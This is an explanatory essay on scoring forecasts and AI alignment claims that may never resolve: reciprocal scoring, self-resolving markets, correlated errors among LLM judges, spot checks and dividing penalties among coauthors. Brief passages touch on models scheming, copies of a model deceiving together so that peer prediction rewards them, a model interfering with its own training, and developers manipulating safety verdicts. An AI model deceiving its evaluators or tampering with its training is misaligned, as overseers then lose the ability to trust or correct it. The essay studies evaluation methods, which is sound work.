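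An organiser can make the first three assumptions more likely to hold by choosing people with a reputation for rigour, publishing their track records and offering enough money. Whether the fourth holds depends on the question. People who seriously study the oil price may well reach similar forecasts, but serious researchers often disagree about whether a model is scheming.

The argument also assumes that a single dissenter can cancel the prize, but Karger and colleagues recommend scoring people against the other panel's median, which one dissenter hardly affects. If 11 members of a panel say 0 and Anna says 500 million, the median is still 0. Everyone else can keep saying 0 without penalty, and only Anna loses. If the organiser used the average instead, Anna would raise it to about 42 million. Members of the other panel would raise their forecasts to match, Anna's colleagues would respond,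 and the only stable point would be 500 million. Karger and colleagues chose the median for their studies so that a few outliers couldn't distort the results. Under that rule, removing the lazy equilibria takes a majority known to be careful on one of the panels, rather than one such person.

### The best report in the model

Karger and colleagues also give a model in which forecasters care about the truth for its own sake. Let α be the weight a forecaster puts on being right and π the weight of the prize for being close to the others' average. (The model uses the average for simplicity.) If b is the forecaster's best estimate of the truth and m is the average they expect from the others, the best report is

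f = (αb + πm) / (α + π)

The printed formula leaves out the division, so its weights don't add up to one. Suppose the panels are estimating how many of 1,000 lies the probe would catch in everyday use. Ruth's best estimate is 875, she expects the others to average 937.5, and the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth. The printed formula gives her best report as 4,625 lies out of 1,000. With the division, it is 925.

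In the paper's model, the two estimates are always equal, so this compromise never arises. Each forecaster's only information is one independent, unbiased piece of evidence. That evidence is therefore the forecaster's best guess about both the truth and everyone else's average, so reporting it honestly is the best strategy. A larger prize also makes it worthwhile to collect more precise evidence.

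The result changes once forecasters share some evidence. Suppose everyone has read a published test suggesting that the probe catches 950 lies, and each forecaster has also run a private check of equal reliability. Ruth's check suggests 800, so her honest estimate is halfway between them, at 875. But in a large panel the errors in the private checks cancel out, while every forecast gives weight to the same published figure. To match the average, Ruth has to give that figure more weight than she otherwise would, and so does everyone else. With a prize weight of four, forecasters end up giving their private checks a weight of only one sixth, so Ruth forecasts 925.

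If forecasters care only about the prize, their forecasts end up reflecting none of their private evidence. Ruth's best forecast of the others' average gives her own check half the weight they give theirs. Everyone reasons the same way, so the weight keeps halving until every forecaster reports 950.

### Evidence the other panel hasn't seen

*Better scoring rules* (Sempere, 2022) makes this objection by comparing reciprocal scoring to a Keynesian beauty contest, where people win by picking the faces that others will pick, whatever they think of the faces themselves. Forecasters likewise have no direct incentive to predict reality. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) proves a general version. When a scorer pays people for matching each other, they report common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Without outcomes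 to check against, this is essentially the most any method can obtain, unless the scorer can assume something about how evidence is spread among people.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose using large teams that share information freely. Suppose a forecaster has read an article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it.

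The answer is sensitive to both numbers. The flaw Ruth found lowered her probability that the verdict is sound from 0.8 to 0.4. We assume that the other panel's median will be 0.4 if anyone there finds the flaw and 0.8 if nobody does.

| Chance that each member finds the flaw | Panel size | Chance that the whole panel misses it | Ruth's best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 12 | 28% | 0.51 |
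| 1% | 50 | 61% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 12 | 89% | 0.75 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that whoever finds the flaw convinces at least half of the panel. If the evidence is a log file that only the developer's staff can open, no outside panel is large enough. Lehmann thinks comparing groups gives people more reason to reveal private evidence, but doubts that an expert's private evidence will usually show up in the other group's median.

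The median would be a flawed reference answer even if everyone were honest. Suppose 12 forecasters have read the published test and each has run an independent check, and all 13 pieces of evidence are equally reliable. The best combined estimate gives the published test a weight of about 8%. Each forecaster's honest estimate gives it 50%, so the average of their estimates does too. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that reweighting the forecasters can't fix this, because any weight on a person's forecast applies to both their shared and private information. Averages work well when most of the information is shared, but tend to be underconfident when it isn't.

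Two friends on different panels could also agree on a number in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the panels anonymous, using more than two, and comparing each forecaster with randomly chosen members of the other panels. They also suggest having outside judges award prizes for the best written reasoning, to discourage laziness.

### Testing the method on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues' first study used questions that would resolve within a month. In early June 2021, 1,284 people, recruited online, forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, and share and oil prices. For each quantity, they gave five percentiles of a probability distribution, from the 5th to the 95th.

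The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. They told another that the money would go to the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in an earlier government-funded tournament. They told the control group that five winners would be chosen at random. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is more accurate.

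| Group | Central forecasts | Full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did almost exactly as well as scoring on the outcome (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. For full distributions, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome scoring (p = 0.03), which suggests participants in the reciprocal group judged the range of uncertainty less well. The two scored groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey and consulted similar numbers of sources.

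The study can't show that the two methods are equally accurate. The margin of error on the difference between the groups' average errors is about 0.13, whereas scoring on the outcome improved average accuracy over the control group by only 0.18. Reciprocal scoring could therefore lose a substantial part of that benefit.

A bigger limitation is that the scoring wasn't reciprocal. The participants predicted the superforecasters' forecasts, but the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so the participants' target was tied to the truth. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether people settle into the lazy equilibria that arise when two panels are scored only against each other.

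### Two panels on pandemic policy

In the second study, two teams did predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, the teams, each made up of about a dozen experienced forecasters, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or policy bundles.

The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to work best, preventing more than 40,000 deaths that year. Some later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings. The forecasters had rated a stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several studies found weaker evidence for such orders, although the order the forecasters considered was stricter than many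 real ones.

Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a commentary on the study, points out that both teams could reach the same ranking by copying the same leading paper. The forecasters were too optimistic on the questions that resolved. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but the United States had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

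Some forecasters also adjusted their forecasts strategically, as critics had expected. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%.

### From a month to a century

Success on month-long questions is weak evidence of success on century-long ones. Today's oil price is a good guide to next month's, so predicting the superforecasters' answer is nearly the same task as predicting the price itself, and anyone who looks up today's price will come close to both. For a question about human extinction, there is no such figure to look up, and forecasters can score well by learning each other's opinions. Nobody has a record of accurate century-long forecasts either, so the organiser can't know which people to put on the panels. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger,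 Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that the method would be worth using on such risks even if its benefits reached only one to five years ahead.

The largest use of reciprocal scoring on long-range questions so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. According to Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for all questions about years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal score depended only on their predictions of the two groups' answers.

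Separating the two answers protects private evidence. Ruth could report 0.4 as her own view and still predict that the others would say 0.8. But the score then does not directly reward her for the accuracy of her own view. The organisers have to hope that people who predict others well are also good at judging the risk.

The forecasters who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The table shows the median probabilities for two outcomes by 2100: that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and that it reduces the population to below 5,000.

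| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 3% | 0.24% |

The "best" groups are the top fifth, which is only five people for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the same pattern for every source of risk.

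People with low estimates could have earned good reciprocal scores by assuming that others thought as they did and happening to hold a typical view, so those scores are not a strong reason to trust the low estimates more. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake lowers a reciprocal score whether or not the worry is justified. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and that their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

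The tournament also casts doubt on the assumption that people who put in the effort will reach the same answer. After four months of discussion, with a financial incentive to persuade others, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had changed their views much. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* was published, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that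 an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

So the group with better reciprocal scores did worse on the resolved questions closest to the disagreement about AI. These four questions are hardly independent, since one unexpected burst of progress could explain all four results, and Hadshar mentions evidence that reciprocal scores generally correlate with short-range accuracy. The institute also found no link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. The resolved questions therefore don't show whether the low or high estimates deserve more trust. The next large set of questions is due to resolve in 2030.

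### Paying people to predict a later forecast

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts by people who are equally well informed. A scorer could instead compare each forecast with a later one by somebody who knows more. *Mantic Monday* suggests doing this with a chain of prediction markets for a question about 2100. A market today would pay out according to the price in a second market five years from now, which would pay out according to a third, and so on until the last market settles on the actual outcome. Traders would wait five years for their money instead of about eighty, which matters because people discount late payments heavily.

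Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, remove the actual outcome altogether. Their market works as follows.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds whatever private evidence they have, and reports a probability.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. When it ends, the last forecast becomes the reference answer.
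4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them earns a payment for moving the forecast closer to the reference answer.

Write q for a forecaster's report, q₀ for the forecast just before it, and r for the final forecast. The payment, where higher is better, is

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

If Omar moves the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7, he earns 0.11 when it ends at 0.9 and loses 0.11 when it ends at 0.4. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so if everyone reports the same number, the market pays only the flat fees. The random ending matters because a forecaster who knew they were last would know that their report couldn't affect their pay.

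The better-informed forecaster can stand in for the truth because of a property of Bayesian beliefs. Suppose Omar believes the safety verdict with probability 0.7, and one more reviewer will follow him. As in the peer prediction example, that reviewer gets the impression "safe" 90% of the time if the verdict is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Omar expects the impression "safe" with probability 0.75, which would raise the forecast to 0.84. Otherwise, it would fall to 0.28. The average is

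0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.70

which is exactly what Omar believes now. He can't predict which way new evidence will move an honest forecast, so his best prediction of the final forecast is his own belief.

This arrangement also handles private evidence better than reciprocal scoring. Ruth doesn't need someone else to find the same flaw independently, because later reviewers see her report and can infer that she found something. If they make that inference, moving the forecast from 0.8 to 0.4 earns her 0.38 on average. If they ignore her and the forecast returns to 0.8, she loses 0.33. A real market would therefore have to let her explain the flaw in writing.

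### Misleading the next reviewer

A forecaster can profit by deceiving later reviewers, since they believe what they see. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.8 and Lena, another reviewer, finds no flaw. Her honest report is 0.9, which earns her 0.04 on average. If she pretends to have found a flaw, she reports 0.4. With only one reviewer after her, who believes her, she expects a final forecast of about 0.53 and earns 0.16 on average.

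When two reviewers follow her, their evidence offsets more of her lie, and she loses 0.01 on average by telling it. For this reason, Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last k forecasters a flat fee, so that everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast has at least k people after them. They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium for a large enough k.

The required number of later reviewers can be large. If the forecast had stood at 0.9, Lena would have needed three reviewers after her to make honesty the better choice. The paper's general formula, which is safe for any forecast, gives k = 23 for reviewers as good as these and about 600 for reviewers who miss 80% of false verdicts instead of 40%. The formula is cautious, so a smaller number may often be enough, but few alignment claims have even 23 qualified reviewers.

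The number of forecasters on flat fees also affects who gets paid for accuracy. To score about 20 forecasters in addition to the 23 on flat fees, the organiser would end the market with probability 1/43 after each report. Each forecaster would have a 42% chance of receiving only the flat fee. The organiser could pay people sooner by scoring each of them against the forecaster k places later, but the total cost would then have no upper limit.

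Srinivasan and colleagues also assume that forecasters are rational, share a prior and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Language models could supply hundreds of reviewers cheaply, but if they were copies of one model, the market would end on a confident forecast based on only one reviewer's knowledge.

### Can someone buy the answer?

A developer may value a verdict of "safe" much more than any payment from the market. If it pushes the price in an ordinary prediction market away from the truth, other traders can easily profit by pushing it back, because the market eventually settles on the actual outcome. But if a market settles on its own price, the manipulator may win, and then the traders who resisted lose money.

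Random stopping gives some protection. If five of 43 reviewers secretly work for the developer and everyone arrives in random order, there is a 12% chance that one of the five makes the final forecast. But the other 38 also see the manipulated reports and may believe them. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts to reduce random variation in payments, and this would also reduce any single reviewer's influence. They also mention that an organiser with some trusted forecasters could place them at the end. That seems the better choice for a safety verdict. The funder would need to pay those reviewers well and keep them independent of the developer, but wouldn't have to trust everyone else.

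The organiser could also promise to use the real outcome if one ever arrives. Even a small chance of that would give people some reason to resist a manipulated forecast. The promise wouldn't help with a claim about a model's motives that no evidence could settle. For such claims, it isn't clear that later forecasters would know more than earlier ones, and if they don't, there is no reason to treat their forecasts as a substitute for the truth.

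### Do people trade honestly in these markets?

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, compared a self-resolving market with an ordinary one in a laboratory experiment and found that people traded in very similar ways in both. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had predicted this. They reasoned that traders need a common point to coordinate on, and that the question itself is the only thing they can all be expected to notice, so traders should develop a convention of taking the question at face value and betting on the answer.

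They call the experiment a case study, and its results are encouraging but limited. When giving safety verdicts, though, forecasters might fall into the habit of always saying "safe" instead of taking the question at face value.

The random-stopping design is supported by proofs, and Srinivasan and colleagues say experiments are the most important next step. They describe results from earlier tests of similar methods as mixed. As with peer prediction, researchers could test the market on alignment claims that resolve quickly. They could also secretly pay a few participants to push for the wrong answer, to see how much manipulation the market can withstand.

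## Choosing a method when the judges may share an error

No scoring formula can detect a mistake that every judge makes. A funder should therefore score a report against an outcome wherever it can get one, and use other people's answers only for the remaining claims.

### Five questions to ask in order

1. Will an outcome arrive by itself before the final deadline?
2. If not, could someone produce one by running a test?
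3. Can the evidence settle the claim either way, or only refute it?
4. If nothing will settle the claim, how many qualified judges can answer separately?
5. Do those judges share training, an employer or an AI model?

| Answers | Method |
|---|---|
| An outcome will arrive and can go either way | Record the claim, wait, then apply the Brier loss |
| Tests could settle such claims, but the funder can't afford to test them all | Draw claims at random and divide each loss by the chance of selection |
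| Evidence can refute the claim but not confirm it | Use the corrected charge, if the author could afford to pay it |
| Nothing will settle the claim, but three or more separate judges can review it and dozens like it | Use surrogate scoring, with a few tested claims as a check |
| Nothing will settle the claim, and it is a one-off with two dozen or more separate judges | Use reciprocal scoring, or a sequence of reviewers that ends with trusted ones |
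| Nothing will settle the claim, and the judges are too few or likely to share an error | Pay a flat fee for written reviews, publish them and leave the author unscored |

The table leaves out the Bayesian truth serum because experiments have produced little evidence that its formula makes people more honest. The last row will probably apply to many of the most important safety verdicts, since few people are qualified to judge and most of them work closely together.

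### Eleven judges who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose 11 judges each give the right verdict on 80% of claims. If they err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least six err on the same claim, which happens about 1.2% of the time. If they all err on the same claims, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge. The 11 would then agree on every claim, and their verdicts would look perfect to anyone who couldn't check the answers.

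The middle row of the next table shows an intermediate case, in which all 11 judges fall for the same persuasive mistake on 10% of claims and their other mistakes are independent.

| Errors that all judges make together | Majority is wrong | All 11 agree | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 9% | 1 in 4 million |
| Half | 10% | 35% | 29% |
| All | 20% | 100% | 20% |

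In the middle row, a unanimous verdict is less reliable than a split one. Because the judges also make independent mistakes, at least one of them dissents on most of the claims that the majority gets right, whereas they all agree on the 10% of claims where the persuasive mistake fools everyone. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because the new judges would be fooled on those claims too.

Every verification-free method calculates scores only from what the judges write. If a true claim and a false one lead the judges to give identical answers, predictions and arguments, any formula must give the two claims' authors identical scores for identical reports. If even one judge avoids the mistake, the responses to the two claims differ and a formula can use that difference, although it may still favor the majority's answer.

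### What agreement among AI judges is worth

Statisticians summarise the overlap between judges as an effective number of judges. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of n judges is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the middle row above, ρ is 0.44, so the 11 judges are worth about two. However many judges the funder adds, the figure never exceeds 1/ρ.

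*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72% of items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers to learn from. However, the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the sample deliberately included many items that divided the annotators. Some of the shared errors may therefore be different readings of the sentences rather than mistakes.

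More capable judges may share errors even more often. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five smaller open models gave only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Mislabelled examples could explain part of this correlation, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong when the benchmark's own answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this check only for the ten weaker judges, which make many more errors of their own.

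It isn't clear how much a funder gains by choosing models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap substantially more between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the strongest models (0.40 between Google's models and 0.42 between models from different companies). Using a different kind of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and ordinary language models tend to make the same mistakes when they grade work against a rubric.

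### Why copies of one model are the hard case

Asking the same model 11 times removes its random slips but leaves every mistake that comes from its training. Bowkis and colleagues add that models trained against the same reward model, the system that grades their answers during training, inherit its biases. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

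A scorer could measure how much the judges' errors overlap on claims that have already resolved, but the overlap may be different on claims that resolve late or never. Bowkis and colleagues point out that it can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every result that assumed models couldn't do this would fail at once. They also warn that results can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated, so checking pairs isn't enough.

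Copies may also share a motive to deceive, and peer prediction can reward deception once half of them are deceptive. But in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, when the expert model was very small, each copy would generally have scored better by being honest, no matter how many of the others were deceptive.

Adding weaker models of a different kind brings in separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of 0.07. When they added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, its effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3%. Weaker judges may be more useful for flagging claims than for outvoting better judges, so a funder could test the claims on which the weaker judges disagree with the rest.

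### How far alignment researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a benchmark Anthropic released in August 2026, shows how far human judgements of alignment research agree. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each proposal, four of them scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

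The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one such confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. AI models did so about 41% to 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was only narrowly better than chance.

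The target in TASTE is a researcher's preference, not whether the proposed study would succeed. A model that scored 100% would have learned to predict the researchers' mistakes along with their insights. Agreement can't tell the two apart. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability a, and err independently, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Two researchers whose errors are independent will agree on about 77% of yes-or-no judgments if each is right 87% of the time, and also if each is right 13% of the time. The second possibility is far-fetched for researchers judging proposals, but less so when a whole field holds a mistaken belief.

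In the researchers' discussions, about 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. This is a problem for the many peer prediction methods that assume a common prior. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. These errors are fairly harmless for scoring, since two people seldom misread the same line in the same way.

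The models shared the mistake of giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. A panel of these models would tend to agree on the wrong proposal for the same reason.

### When spot checks beat peer prediction

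Judges can also save effort by relying on something irrelevant, such as the laboratory's fame. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies reviewers who can either examine an item carefully or rely on a signal that everyone can see without effort. When students grade each other's essays, this signal might be the formatting.

Gao and colleagues prove that if a scorer has only the reviewers' answers and doesn't know in advance how the signals behave, no method can guarantee that careful work pays best, because the scorer can't tell which signal the reviewers are reporting. They then let a trusted evaluator check a random share of the items, and compare paying a flat fee for the unchecked items with paying by peer prediction. For a large set of methods, peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed, and it can increase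 the number.

In an example with invented numbers, a funder pays a reviewer $5,000 when their verdict matches the trusted one. A careful review costs the reviewer $500 in effort and matches 80% of the time, while judging by the laboratory's name matches 50% of the time. If the funder checks a share p of verdicts and pays a flat fee for the rest, careful work earns an average of p × 0.3 × $5,000 more per review, which covers the $500 once p reaches one third.

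Now suppose the funder replaces the flat fee with $5,000 for agreeing with another reviewer. Careful reviewers agree 68% of the time, but reviewers who go by the name always agree. For careful work to pay everyone better, p must satisfy

p × 0.3 × 5,000 − (1 − p) × 0.32 × 5,000 ≥ 500

so the funder has to check at least 68% of verdicts, about twice as many. Doubling every payment would halve the share needed with a flat fee, to 17%, but would lower it only to 60% with payments for agreement. The proof also covers methods that compare answers across many claims and, under some conditions, the robust truth serum.

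Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that the result depends on restrictive assumptions: that payments are fixed and added up claim by claim, and that the low-effort signal produces perfect agreement. In their simulation, 50 reviewers competed for prizes and had no low-effort signal to share. At moderate effort, several peer prediction methods motivated reviewers about as well as checking half of all answers. But the simulation assumed that reviewers honestly report what they find, and Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort signals exist in many real settings. Alignment has plenty of them, including the answer a popular chatbot gives.

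A scorer who knows which low-effort signal the judges share can partly correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) covers workers who copy their answers from a language model. The scorer also asks a language model, and compares workers' answers only across questions to which the model gave the same answer. Copied answers then match as often on different questions as on the same one, so they earn nothing. The same method works on reviewers who answer "safe" for every famous laboratory, if the scorer compares famous laboratories only with each other. In tests with five language models, the conditions for catching simple copying held when the scorer used the same model as the workers, but the stricter conditions for catching every kind of cheating usually failed. The method also doesn't correct mistakes that reviewers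 make after honest, careful work.

### Interim scores and final settlement

Peer scores can still be useful before a claim's outcome is known, as long as little money depends on them and the outcome replaces them when it comes. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting platform that would pay rewards when facts confirm a forecast and give provisional scores, from peer prediction and similar methods, to forecasts that nobody can check yet. SCORE had a similar split between early survey prizes and later market payouts.

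Testing a few claims can show whether the interim scores deserve any trust. In the earlier surrogate scoring example, a shared mistake led the scorer to estimate that reviewers approve 0.7% of false verdicts when they actually approve 40%. Suppose the funder tests 20 similar claims and four turn out to be false. If the estimate were right, a given reviewer would have only a 3% chance of having approved at least one of the four. At the actual rate, the chance is 87%. So even a small sample can expose a large shared error, provided that reviewers also make that error on testable claims.

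In the lie-detector example, the three authors reported a probability of 0.8 for their claim in December 2026. The funder has promised them 40 × (1 − Brier loss) when the claim resolves. In January 2027, three reviewers from separate organisations say whether they expect the probe to pass. Tested claims suggest that such reviewers reject 10% of true claims and accept 40% of false ones. At these rates, surrogate scoring assigns a loss of −0.08 for each reviewer who expects a pass and 1.12 for each who doesn't. Two expect a pass and one doesn't, so the average loss is 0.32. The funder pays an advance of 10 × (1 − 0.32), or 6.80, and will deduct it from the final payment.

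| Date | What happens | Loss on record | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Two of three reviewers expect a pass | 0.32, provisional | 6.80 |
| January 2028, if the probe fails | The test refutes the claim | 0.64, final | 7.60 |
| January 2028, if the probe passes | The test confirms the claim | 0.04, final | 31.60 |

The final loss replaces the provisional one, so the reviewers affect when the authors are paid but not how much they receive in total. This greatly reduces the damage from a shared error. Even if the authors know that a convincing chart will persuade all three reviewers, their best report rises only from 0.80 to 0.81, because a larger advance is worth little to them at a discount rate of 10% a year.

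When the result arrives, the funder should score the reviewers too. If the probe fails, the two who expected a pass were wrong, and the funder can update its estimate of how often reviewers accept false claims. If all three had been copies of one model, they would probably have given the same answer, and the funder should count a shared wrong answer as one mistake.

If nobody can ever settle a claim, its score stays provisional. The funder should publish that score separately and leave it out of the author's average loss, because a good peer score may only mean that the reviewers made the same mistake as the author.

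## Dividing a penalty among coauthors

The lie-detector claim has three authors, who jointly stated one probability, 0.8. If the probe fails its test, they share a single loss of 0.64. Suppose the funder turns that loss into a $12,000 penalty. How the funder divides the penalty affects how carefully each author checks the work and whether anyone later admits a mistake.

### Four ways to divide a penalty of 12

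Suppose the probe failed because some of its training examples were mislabeled. Author 1 assembled the examples and would have caught the mistake by rereading them. Authors 2 and 3 each saw half of the evidence, so they would have caught it only by comparing what they had seen. The paper's contribution statement credits author 1 with 50% of the work, author 2 with 30% and author 3 with 20%.

| Rule | Author 1 | Author 2 | Author 3 | Total |
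|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays in full | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Equal split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Stated contribution | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Contribution statements are easy to use because many papers already have them. But they measure work, and someone can do half the work on a paper without working on the part that was wrong. Authors also want a large share when a paper succeeds and a small one when it fails, so the funder should use only a statement they signed before publication.

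The Shapley value, from game theory, measures how much difference each author's care would have made. If the authors became careful one at a time, at some point the careful ones could together prevent the error, and the author who had just joined them would take the whole penalty of 12. Each author's Shapley value is the average penalty they would take over all possible orders.

| Order in which authors become careful | Who makes the difference |
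|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Author 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Author 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Author 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Author 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Author 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Author 2 |

Author 1 makes the difference in four of the six orders and receives 4/6 of the penalty of 12, or 8. Authors 2 and 3 each make the difference in one order and receive 2.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, and show that no other method has all the properties they want. They explain why it isn't enough to ask what each person could have changed alone. If 10 of 100 fishermen overfish, a lake's fish will die out. If each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, each can truthfully say that holding back would have made no difference, so by that test nobody is to blame. A paper with many authors can go wrong in the same way if everyone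 assumes that nobody else will check the data.

Their measure also reduces a group's blame if preventing the harm would have been costly. The group's blame is the amount by which it could have lowered the probability of the harm, multiplied by

(N − extra cost) / N

where N sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose N is 10 and comparing notes would have cost authors 2 and 3 an extra 5, while rereading the examples would have cost author 1 almost nothing. The blame for authors 2 and 3 as a pair falls from 12 to 6, and the Shapley shares become 10, 1 and 1. Friedenberg and Halpern add that judges may use the beliefs a person ought to have had, as they would for a drunk driver who felt safe to drive. An author who trusted the labels without ever looking at them would therefore have a poor excuse.

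The Shapley value is hard to apply because judges have to decide which groups of authors could have prevented the error, and ten authors form 1,023 possible groups. Other rules need the same information and can divide the penalty very differently. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) examines one that limits each group's blame to the difference that group could have made. In the example, that rule would assign author 1 the full penalty of 12. If preventing the error had required care from all three authors, it would assign nobody a penalty, whereas the Shapley value would assign them 4 each. The Shapley value seems the better choice when an investigation has established how the error arose, but most refutations don't include such an investigation.

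### Why sharing a penalty discourages care

Suppose a careful check takes time that an author values at 2 and lowers the chance of a refutation by 0.3. If every author receives the full penalty of 12, the check reduces the author's expected penalty by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so it is worth doing. Under an equal split, each author receives 4, so the check reduces the expected penalty by only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the author skips it.

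All three authors can end up worse off as a result. Say a refutation has a 90% chance if nobody checks, and each author's check lowers that chance by 30 percentage points. If all three check, each spends 2 and there is no penalty. If nobody checks, each author's expected penalty is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Yet whatever the others do, each author saves 2 by skipping the check and adds only 1.2 to their own expected penalty.

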